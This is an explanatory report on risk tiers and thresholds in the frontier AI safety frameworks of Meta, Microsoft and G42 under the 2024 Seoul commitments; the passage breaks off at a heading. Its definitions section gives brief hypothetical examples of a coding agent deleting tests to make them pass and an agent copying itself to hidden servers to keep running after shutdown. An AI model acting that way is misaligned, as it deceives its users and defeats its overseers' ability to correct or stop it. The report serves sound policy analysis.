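# Risk Tiers in the Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Published under the 2024 Seoul Commitments

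## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks written to meet them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the summit, six months after the first one at Bletchley Park in England. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing severe risks from its most capable models and deciding how to respond. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

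The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists all sixteen signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, NAVER and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Three of the sixteen already had such a policy. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI later that year, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shortly before the summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the commitments took inspiration from those three documents. In effect, the other signatories agreed to write similar policies.

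### What the companies promised

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, keeps a full copy of the commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs, of which II, III and IV are the most important.

In paragraph II, the companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether a model has crossed or is approaching one. They also agreed to explain publicly how they chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. Paragraph III covers measures to keep risk within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour and strongly securing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Under paragraph IV, a company may continue developing and deploying a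 model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no measure can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The other paragraphs are less strict. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to keep investing in this work, to assign responsibility for it internally, and to be open about how they carry it out, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the assessment. They may revise their approach later if they publicly explain why.

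The commitments do not require graded tiers. A company can set a single threshold between tolerable and intolerable risk for each danger, as Amazon later did in its framework. The companies also did not agree on what a threshold should measure. A closing note allows thresholds based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, the setting in which a model runs, or other factors. "The model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent" describes a capability, while "the yearly chance of a thousand deaths stays under one in a million" is an estimate of risk, and a model could easily breach one threshold but not the other. The note also states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so. This could mean that any informed outsider should be able to check, or only that the company can.

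Paragraphs II and IV also fit together badly when a threshold is a capability rather than an estimate of risk. Under paragraph II, the threshold is the point where risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Under paragraph IV, the risk left over after safeguards has to stay below that same threshold. A good filter on a model's answers lowers the risk but leaves the model as capable as it was before. A company with capability thresholds therefore has to devise a second test for whether its safeguards are good enough.

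"Loss of control" and "misalignment" do not appear in the text either. The closest phrase is "foreseeable use and misuse", in paragraph I. One day later, ministers from 27 countries and a European Union representative adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, and wrote of preventing both misuse and misalignment. Companies could treat these dangers as severe risks, but the companies' commitments did not require them to. The omission drew immediate criticism. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the commitments as more real than almost any alternative, but regretted that they did not address alignment,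 control, or the risks of a company using its own models internally to develop AI.

The same post raised a more general worry, that the crucial parts of any such policy, where a company puts its thresholds and whether its safeguards suffice, are also the hardest to write into a joint promise. The Seoul text, for example, does not define "severe". Welcoming the commitments on the day of the signing, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, listed the most pressing concerns as misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop, while Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, spoke of red lines beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous to public safety. Companies also have some discretion over scope, because the commitments apply only to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose ones that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A developer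 that trails the leaders can therefore argue that it has nothing to assess yet.

Governments intended to narrow this freedom. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that the 27 countries would develop shared risk thresholds, and the ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, also asked for thresholds interoperable between companies and countries. The companies had promised only to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

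### Tiers, thresholds and the dangers they track

The frameworks differ in vocabulary as well as substance, so this report uses the following terms. A **tier** is a level to which a framework assigns models, and each tier has its own required measures. A company might put a weak model in a "low" tier and release it freely, but keep a stronger, "high"-tier model in the laboratory. A **threshold** is the criterion a model meets to enter a higher tier, such as "can guide a biology undergraduate through growing a known pathogen". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting rules as if-then commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain capability, the developer applies certain safeguards.

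**Uplift** is how much a model improves someone's ability to do harm, compared with the tools they already have. Suppose 50 students attempt a laboratory planning task with a search engine, and 50 similar students attempt it with the search engine and the model. If 20 succeed without the model and 30 with it, the uplift is 10 more successes. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic chose the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021 in a later version of its framework. A company that compares its model with AI tools already on the market will find less uplift from the same model, because the comparison group also has a capable assistant.

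A **mitigation** is anything that lowers the risk, for example a filter that blocks answers about culturing anthrax.

**Misuse** is deliberate harm by a person using a model, such as a criminal who gets it to write ransomware. **Misalignment** does not require a user who wants to do harm. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent might delete the tests. **Loss of control** means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. An example would be an agent that copied itself to servers its operators could not find and kept running after they switched off the original. Deleting the tests is not loss of control, because the programmer can restore the files and try again.

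Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do. This matters for thresholds because testing a model's capabilities does not by itself show how it will behave when nobody has asked it to cause harm.

### Three frameworks to copy from

Companies writing their first frameworks to meet the commitments could draw on existing ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, with stricter precautions at each level. Level 1 is for models with no significant catastrophic risk, level 2 for those with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and level 3 for those that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Level 4 and above were still undefined in the 2025 version. OpenAI rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical, both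 before and after mitigations. Google DeepMind used critical capability levels, each defined as the minimum a model must be able to do to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. The second version of its framework included some levels for models that deceive their developers.

These designs differ on an issue raised by paragraphs II and IV, whether a model's rating should account for its safeguards. OpenAI's rule, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), allowed the company to deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or below, and to develop it further only if that rating was high or below. Safeguards could therefore lower a model's rating. Under Anthropic's framework, a model that crosses a capability threshold stays above it regardless of safeguards, and the company has to raise its protections to the standard for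 that threshold. Both approaches may often lead to the same result, a dangerous model behind strong safeguards. But a reader who sees "high" or "critical" in a newer framework needs to know whether the word describes the model alone or the model with its safeguards.

All three companies have since rewritten their policies. OpenAI dropped its two lower grades in 2025 and kept "high" and "critical". Anthropic issued a third version in February 2026. The companies that published frameworks for the Paris summit worked from the older designs.

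### Who published, and when

The number of signatories had grown from sixteen to twenty by the time of the Paris summit. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update on 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported the same day that the new signatories were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

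Most of the new frameworks were published just before or during the summit. Meta published on 3 February, G42 on 6 February, Microsoft on 8 February and Amazon on about 9 February (its file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests final edits that weekend). xAI published a draft on 10 February, as the summit opened. The copy that METR linked to in March has 20 February in its file name, so xAI probably reposted or changed it afterwards. Cohere published on 11 February, the summit's last day. NAVER had published earlier. Nvidia's framework was out by March 2025, when METR included it in the survey, but it is unclear whether it met the deadline.

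METR, a non-profit that had proposed policies of this kind in 2023, reviewed the twelve frameworks that existed at the time and recorded which common elements each contained. Three of those elements relate directly to paragraphs II and IV. The table gives METR's findings for the eight companies just named.

| Company | First published | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
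|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (draft) | 10 February 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | No | No | No |
| NAVER | Before February 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | No | No | No |

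The three companies without capability thresholds have not necessarily broken their commitments, because the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold. The gaps in the last two columns are harder to excuse. Every signatory promised not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case, but only Meta, G42 and Microsoft had written conditions for halting both. The promise binds a company whether or not its framework repeats it, but paragraph IV also calls for explicit processes, and without them nobody outside the company can know what would trigger a halt. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) adds conditions for halting deployment to xAI's entry and conditions for halting development to Nvidia's. The rest of these entries are unchanged.

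The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracked the commitments, was harsher. Its press release of 19 February 2025, preserved as the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), concluded that most of the original sixteen companies had failed to meet every part of the commitments. It named Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, as well as Mistral, which had not.

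Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework: the three pioneers, the eight companies in the table, and Magic. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six with none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are borderline. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* counts eight defaulters, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are counted as defaulters. The most recent count, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), has the same six names as METR's list. Its text postdates February 2026.

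MiniMax and 01.AI had little time to write a framework because they signed three days before the summit, but a year later they had still published nothing. Inflection had more time and also published no framework, although its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the UK government's press release that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in Paris. Mistral has since signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, but this does not amount to publishing one. Stelling and colleagues point out that Alibaba and DeepSeek, both important developers, neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

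## Meta: tiers set by whether a model makes a catastrophe possible

When Meta wrote its framework, it was publishing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download and planned to keep releasing models openly. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a mistaken release would be harder to undo than if the model were available only through a company's own service. The *Frontier AI Framework* of 3 February 2025 sorts Meta's models into three tiers, Moderate, High and Critical, by how much they would help someone cause one of six catastrophes.

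Meta (2025) still calls the document its first iteration in version 1.1, the last edition before an April 2026 rewrite. The rewrite's change log has no entry for version 1.1, so the edits since February 2025 were probably minor.

### From catastrophes to tests

Meta starts from the events it wants to prevent, which it calls outcomes, and works backwards to the abilities a model would need to make them possible, whereas Google DeepMind's levels are based on what a model can do.

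Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. It must be plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a causal path to it and describe at least one scenario along that path that testers can simulate. It must be catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. It must be net new, meaning that nobody can bring it about today at that scale, with that level of skill or at that cost. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to stop it.

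The criteria exclude ordinary phishing, which is not net new because criminals already do it. A gradual loss of trust in elections would probably fail the fourth criterion. The first criterion excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate, however serious. Meta excludes such dangers because it wants a framework it can apply and decisions it can base on evidence. Six outcomes met the criteria, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. Meta did not include loss of control until 2026.

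| Outcome | Threat scenarios | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network | The model runs a whole operation, such as ransoming a company or stealing its critical intellectual property | Solving complex security exercises as reliably as a professional |
| Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities before defenders can patch them | The model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real-world code |
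| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams | The model automates scams from grooming the victim to moving the money | Carrying out long tasks with the web and other tools |
| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups become able to do complex scientific and laboratory work | Graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry |
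| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group produces such an agent, or raises a lesser one to that level | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality |
| CB 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster | PhD-level proficiency and use of biological design tools |

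A threat scenario covers an essential part of the path to the outcome, and its enabling capabilities are the skills a model would need to carry it out. Meta keeps the detailed steps private while it works out how to balance openness against security.

Meta first tests an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the model is good enough at the enabling capabilities, Meta runs further tests to see whether it would let someone carry out the scenario, and may run an uplift study. Otherwise, training continues. The framework has no cut-off scores at either stage because, according to Meta, evaluation methods are not yet advanced enough to set them. Experts therefore discuss the evidence, and senior managers approve the result.

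The lowest tier, Moderate, covers any model that would not give significant uplift towards any threat scenario, including harmless models. Meta may release these. A model is High if it gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Meta does not release it, restricts access to a core research team, and adds mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate. A model is Critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario. Meta then stops development, limits access to a small number of experts, and protects the model from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The security rule for High models has no such qualification, even though High is the less dangerous tier.

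### One model in each tier

The second cyber outcome shows how the tiers are meant to work. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the developer does not know about and so has had no time to fix.

Suppose Meta is training a model that is getting better at programming. At the first checkpoint, it can solve textbook exercises but cannot reliably find and exploit flaws in complex, real-world code. It gives no significant uplift, so it falls in the Moderate tier. If training ended there, Meta could release it.

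A few months later the model has the enabling capability. Meta gives the model to one group of security experts, while a second group has only existing tools. The first group finds serious flaws much faster, but its members still have to direct the search and finish the work themselves. The model is now in the High tier because it helps a great deal but does not enable the scenario, which requires automated discovery and exploitation. Meta keeps it inside the core research team and can release it only after refusal training, filters or other mitigations bring the risk down to moderate.

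After more training, the model does the whole job alone, on popular software with every best-practice protection, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. If nobody could do this without the model, the model uniquely enables the scenario. In that case, Meta pauses development, tries to mitigate the risk, and holds a new threat-modelling exercise to see whether anything would still prevent the scenario from leading to the catastrophe.

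Patching might prevent the outcome, which requires the attack to come before defenders can find and patch the flaws, but the threat scenario does not mention it. If the experts concluded that software companies would patch in time, Meta would add that barrier to the framework as a new threat scenario and test the model again. If the model could not overcome the new barrier, it could go back to High. If the experts found no further barrier, Meta would stop developing the model until it had identified adequate mitigations.

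The model could therefore drop a tier without changing. Meta argues that a catastrophe has many steps, and a model that completes one of them has not necessarily made the catastrophe possible. This is reasonable, but it fits badly with Meta's description of its threat scenarios as "potentially sufficient" to produce the outcome. If a model fails a test, Meta treats the scenario as essential and concludes that the model does not make the catastrophe possible, but if the model passes, Meta checks whether the scenario was sufficient. This second check also gives a company with a valuable Critical model a strong incentive to find another barrier to the catastrophe, and Meta runs the check itself, with outside experts "where relevant".

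### What "uniquely enable" means

Meta defines a model as Critical if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model's tier therefore depends on what other models can do.

Suppose Meta and a competitor each have a model that can carry out the zero-day scenario. Neither model uniquely enables it, because a criminal who could not get one would use the other. If Meta develops its model second, the model is not Critical, though it would have been if Meta had developed it first.

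The model might not be rated High either. In Meta's uplift studies, the control group can use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If those include the competitor's model, the people using Meta's model may do no better than the control group. Meta would then find no significant uplift, rate its model Moderate and be free to publish the weights.

This approach makes sense if everyone already has access to a dangerous capability, because withholding a second copy then protects nobody. But the competitor's model may have filters, and the competitor can watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without these safeguards. The comparison is fair only if the control group uses the version of the competitor's model available to the public, with all its safeguards on, and Meta does not specify this.

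Meta's reasoning about negative results also has a gap. If a model does not uniquely enable a scenario, Meta concludes that nobody can use it to cause the catastrophe, because an essential part of the path is still a barrier. This is true if the model was too weak, but false if it was strong enough and another model could do the same thing, because the barrier is then already gone.

It is hard to tell where High ends and Critical begins. Every outcome has to be net new, so in theory nobody can achieve it today. Any group that succeeds with a model's help would therefore have failed without it, which means the model has uniquely enabled the scenario. Only models that help with some of the work and leave the rest undone are clearly High. The definitions also give odd results when some groups would succeed without the model. If 100 groups attempt a scenario and a model raises the number of successes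 from none to five, the model is Critical. A model that raises the number from 10 to 90 is not Critical, because the scenario would have occurred anyway. Strictly, it is not High either, because a High model does not enable any scenario.

The consequences of the two tiers also overlap. Both prevent release and require mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate. Only Critical stops development, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice that development had stopped.

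### Whether safeguards count

Version 1.1 is inconsistent on whether a model's safeguards should affect its tier, the issue on which OpenAI and Anthropic differed. In the section defining the thresholds, Meta assigns a model to Critical if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and stops development if the risk also cannot be mitigated. In the summary table, "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context" is part of the definition of Critical. The section on threat modelling is consistent with the table.

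A model that could uniquely enable a scenario but has good safeguards is Critical under the first rule but not under the table. The table does not allow it to be High either, unless Meta rates the model together with its safeguards. The table also makes little sense by itself, because Meta must first implement mitigations to reduce a Critical model's risk to moderate levels. That step would be pointless if the tier contained only models whose risk could not be mitigated.

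The words "in the proposed deployment context" also give Meta some latitude in assigning tiers. A filter can protect a model that runs on Meta's servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. A model might therefore be Critical if Meta releases the weights but not if Meta keeps them private. This is sensible, since the danger is smaller when the weights are private. But the tier then describes a model and a release plan together, and someone who knows only the tier cannot tell which of the two kept it low.

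### Meta's case for starting from outcomes

Meta gives three main reasons for basing its tiers on catastrophic outcomes. First, capabilities can serve good or bad ends, so a rule based on capability alone may treat a useful chemistry assistant as a weapon. Second, a list of outcomes stays relevant longer than a list of capabilities, which change with the technology. Third, a short list of outcomes lets a company concentrate on the most urgent dangers instead of many theoretical ones. For models below Critical, Meta also weighs the benefits when it decides how to develop and release them.

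The first reason is the strongest, because knowing a lot of biology is a long way from making a weapon, and Meta's method at least requires someone to describe the steps in between. But when Meta tests a model, it still uses enabling capabilities to decide whether to look more closely, and some of these are as broad as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the cyber threshold seemed very high and that the commitments were very high-level.

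Meta also revised the outcomes within fourteen months of publishing them, rewording all three cyber outcomes and extending CB 2 to chemical weapons.

### The 2026 rewrite

Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. It keeps the four criteria and three tiers but changes the definitions and required actions.

| Tier | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and the risk cannot be mitigated. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and the risk cannot be mitigated. Develop with mitigations. |
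| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable any scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in version 2) | The model gives no significant uplift. Release. | The model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Deploy. |

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. This test is much easier to meet than the old one. For example, a getaway driver is a material factor in a robbery even if the gang could have hired someone else. High used to depend on significant uplift, and the second half of the Critical definition still includes "uniquely enable", so Meta is not quite accurate when it describes the new phrase in the change log as replacing "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both tiers.

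Version 2 changed Meta's labels more than its rules. The new labels look like a retreat, with "stop development" becoming "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" becoming "deploy with mitigations". But the earlier rules already allowed Meta to resume work on a Critical model once it had identified adequate mitigations, and to release a High model once the risk was down to moderate. Under version 2, Meta will continue developing a Critical model only if its risk assessments are complete and it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Version 2 even describes the security a Critical model needs as "functionally incompatible with continued active development". Its summary table is looser, requiring only that catastrophic risks stay "within acceptable levels".

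Version 2 also fixes several problems with the first framework. Meta now assigns the tier before mitigations and judges the remaining risk separately, although the definition of Critical still includes the phrase "cannot be mitigated". Newly discovered barriers can no longer move a model from Critical back to High. An outcome now counts as net new only if it could not be achieved without general-purpose AI, so it can still qualify if a competitor's model already makes it possible. But the definition of an uplift study still lets the control group use existing AI models.

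The zero-day outcome is broader as well. The software no longer needs every best-practice protection, and the attack no longer has to beat defenders to a patch, but the outcome must now involve large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta has also added a numerical threshold for cyber risk. Testers give the model simple security exercises, with ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, its cyber risk is moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as High and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. One example of a High result is an AI agent producing working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in popular, real-world software.

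The thresholds for safeguards are less demanding. In Meta's example, a model passes this part of the assessment if it refuses or safely answers at least 80 percent of the requests in BioTIER, a test covering information that could support biological weapons, and at least 40 percent under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta may set higher thresholds for more capable models.

### The preparedness reports

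Under version 2, Meta must publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, with the model's tier, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for deploying it. Meta may redact trade secrets, but should explain the redactions where it safely can. Version 1.1 did not require Meta to publish a model's tier. Meta announced the change on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

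Meta has since published at least three full reports and a shorter model card. The first report, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, covers the model that began powering Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The second, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, covers a variant of that model, and the third is the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, summarised the model card for Muse Wonder, Meta's next series of models.

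| Model | Date of report or card | Domains where Meta found High, or could not rule it out, before safeguards | Risk after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 28 April 2026 | Chemical and biological | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June 2026 | Chemical and biological | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Chemical and biological, cyber | Moderate or lower |
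| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Chemical and biological | Moderate or lower |

Meta did not rate any of these models Critical. The 2025 labels paired High with "do not release". Meta released Muse Spark, which had reached High before safeguards. The new rules allow this because the safeguards had reduced the risk, and the old rules probably did too. On BioTIER, the deployed system refused 98 percent of requests, above the 80 percent minimum.

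Muse Spark 1.1 followed much the same path through the new cyber tests as the hypothetical model above. With ten attempts at each exercise, it solved 97 percent of Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level challenges, so Meta moved on to the harder tests. In CyberGym, the model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, and Muse Spark 1.1 reproduced 59 percent of the 1,507 in the test. In ExploitGym, the model has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 5 of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216. Neither test covers the whole zero-day scenario, because neither requires the model to discover an unknown flaw and then exploit it.

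Meta concluded from these results that it could not rule out High, and adopted the rating as a precaution. Elsewhere in the report, it writes more firmly that the model had "demonstrated" capabilities at that level. The release method also contributed to the rating, because outside developers could connect the model to their own tools. The original Muse Spark, available only as a chatbot, had received a cyber rating of moderate or lower. The security company Irregular had also tested that model, and reported in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it could not yet complete an attack scenario from start to finish.

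The 2025 wording could easily have led to a different rating for Muse Spark 1.1. Their developers report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced about 82 and 79 percent of the CyberGym vulnerabilities, respectively. With those models on the market, Muse Spark 1.1 could hardly have uniquely enabled anything, and an uplift study that gave the control group access to them might have found no uplift. Under the new wording, Meta had to ask only whether its own model could be a material factor.

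Meta has not always published its reports alongside its models, and the framework requires them only "in a timely manner". Meta presented Muse Spark on 8 April in *Introducing Muse Spark*, but the report is dated 28 April. When Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, its *Muse Wonder* (2026) linked to the model card, and Pogorelec quotes Meta's promise that a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon".

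## Microsoft and G42: graded capability levels matched to safeguards

Microsoft and G42 stayed closer than Meta to earlier frameworks. Microsoft uses the four grades that OpenAI used at the time, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and like OpenAI it rates a model both before and after safeguards. G42 numbers its levels from 1 to 4 and grades the safeguards instead of the model. In its March 2025 survey, METR looked for nine elements in each framework, and of the nine companies that followed the first three, only Microsoft and G42 had every element. This is a modest distinction because METR recorded only the presence of each element, not its quality. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, the highest score, Anthropic's, was only 34 percent.

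### From training run to release at Microsoft

The procedure in the first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) applies to a model if a Microsoft team is building it to have frontier capabilities, if Microsoft expects it to have them for some other reason, or if its pre-training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a huge body of text. Models pre-trained with more operations tend to perform better, though Microsoft called the link imperfect and planned to revisit the threshold.

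Microsoft then tests the model on benchmarks for six general abilities: general reasoning; scientific and mathematical reasoning; reasoning over long texts; spatial understanding; advanced software engineering; and autonomy, planning and tool use. None of these is dangerous in itself, but Microsoft treats them as leading indicators that a model may also be good at something dangerous. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 percent, since a test that every model passes cannot reveal a jump in ability. It runs them during pre-training, after pre-training and before release, then repeats them at least every six months because a finished model can still improve when developers fine-tune it or give it new tools.

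If the model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it in more depth. Testers try to get the most out of the model, for example by fine-tuning it for the task, connecting it to useful tools or having several copies work together, matching their effort to the resources a real attacker would have. They also consider factors outside the model, including how much it adds to the tools and open-weight models already available. Microsoft then rates the model from Low to Critical on each of three risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy. Under the first version of the framework, it also repeats this assessment at least every six months.

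Microsoft can release a model rated no higher than Medium under its ordinary rules for AI products. If any rating is High or Critical, Microsoft adds safeguards and rates the model again, and the new rating must be Low or Medium. Senior executives or their delegates then decide whether to release the model, and also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what it can do. Staff must argue that the remaining risk is Low or Medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause development and deployment until safeguards are adequate.

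The weak point in Microsoft's framework is the step from benchmarks to deeper assessment. Microsoft defines frontier capabilities as either a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one general ability or better results than theirs in most of them, so a model that only equals the best does not qualify. Suppose a competitor's model can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, and Microsoft trains an equally capable model six months later. The benchmarks would show no jump, so Microsoft would not have to check whether its own model can do the same. Meta's "uniquely enable" test was similarly lenient toward later models, but Meta applied it only after looking for the danger.

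### The four levels

Microsoft defines the levels in words, without cut-off scores, because it wants flexibility while the science of testing models is young.

| Level | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not respond to questions about developing and delivering such weapons, or gives only public information | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
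| Medium | Gives some help to an expert with PhD-level training in developing a known threat | Helps a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing or spoofing by automating part of the planning | Completes software tasks equal to a few hours of human work, but needs a person when complex errors occur or its environment changes |
| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone with, say, a science degree working on a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Completes a range of general tasks equal to multiple days of human work and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert |
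| Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to defeat hardened targets in new ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

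The weapons level depends on who gets the help and how dangerous the weapon is. A model that gives a trained microbiologist some help with a known pathogen is Medium. It is High if it meaningfully helps a biology graduate produce and deliver the same pathogen. It is Critical if it enables someone with no scientific training to do this. A model that helps the microbiologist with a new pathogen is also High, or Critical if the pathogen is highly dangerous.

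Microsoft does not define "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that all current thresholds contain a word of this kind, such as "significant" or "material", and that developers still have to judge how much uplift is too much. Microsoft's baseline is clearer than Meta's because it specifically includes the open-weight models that a criminal could use. But under both companies' frameworks, a model's rating can fall when someone else publishes a stronger one.

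### Late-2026 models on the autonomy scale

As of late 2026, the strongest models are best placed at Microsoft's High level. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is beyond Medium, where tasks take a few hours and a person has to step in when something complicated goes wrong. A model that could manage exactly one working day would fall between Medium's "a few hours" and High's "multiple days", but the strongest models do longer tasks as well. A model can also reach High by doing nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level, whatever their length. The strongest models are not Critical, because no model yet runs the whole of AI research without people.

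This scale has no level between High and Critical, so a model could progress from doing a week's work to doing a year's work and still be rated High until it could replace an entire research department.

If Microsoft built such a model, it would have to protect the weights more strongly, add safeguards and bring the rating down to Medium or Low before release. For weapons, this is straightforward in principle, since a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents loses few customers. But autonomy is what customers pay for. A coding agent rated Medium on autonomy cannot finish several days' work without help, and no filter can remove the ability to work that long alone without damaging the product. Taken literally, the framework would therefore stop Microsoft from selling its own version of the agents that its competitors already sell.

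Microsoft could plausibly avoid a High rating in two ways. It could make the agent stop for human approval every few hours and argue that the product as a whole is only Medium. Or it could argue that its agent adds little risk beyond those already on the market, since the deeper assessment takes account of what people can already use. The second argument would make the autonomy scale much less useful, because models across the industry could become more autonomous together without any of them being rated High.

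Microsoft wrote its framework for models it develops itself, so the scale does not apply to most of the strongest models it distributes. Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models to cloud customers and uses them in its own products, such as the assistant Copilot. Those models come under OpenAI's framework.

### What separates High from Critical

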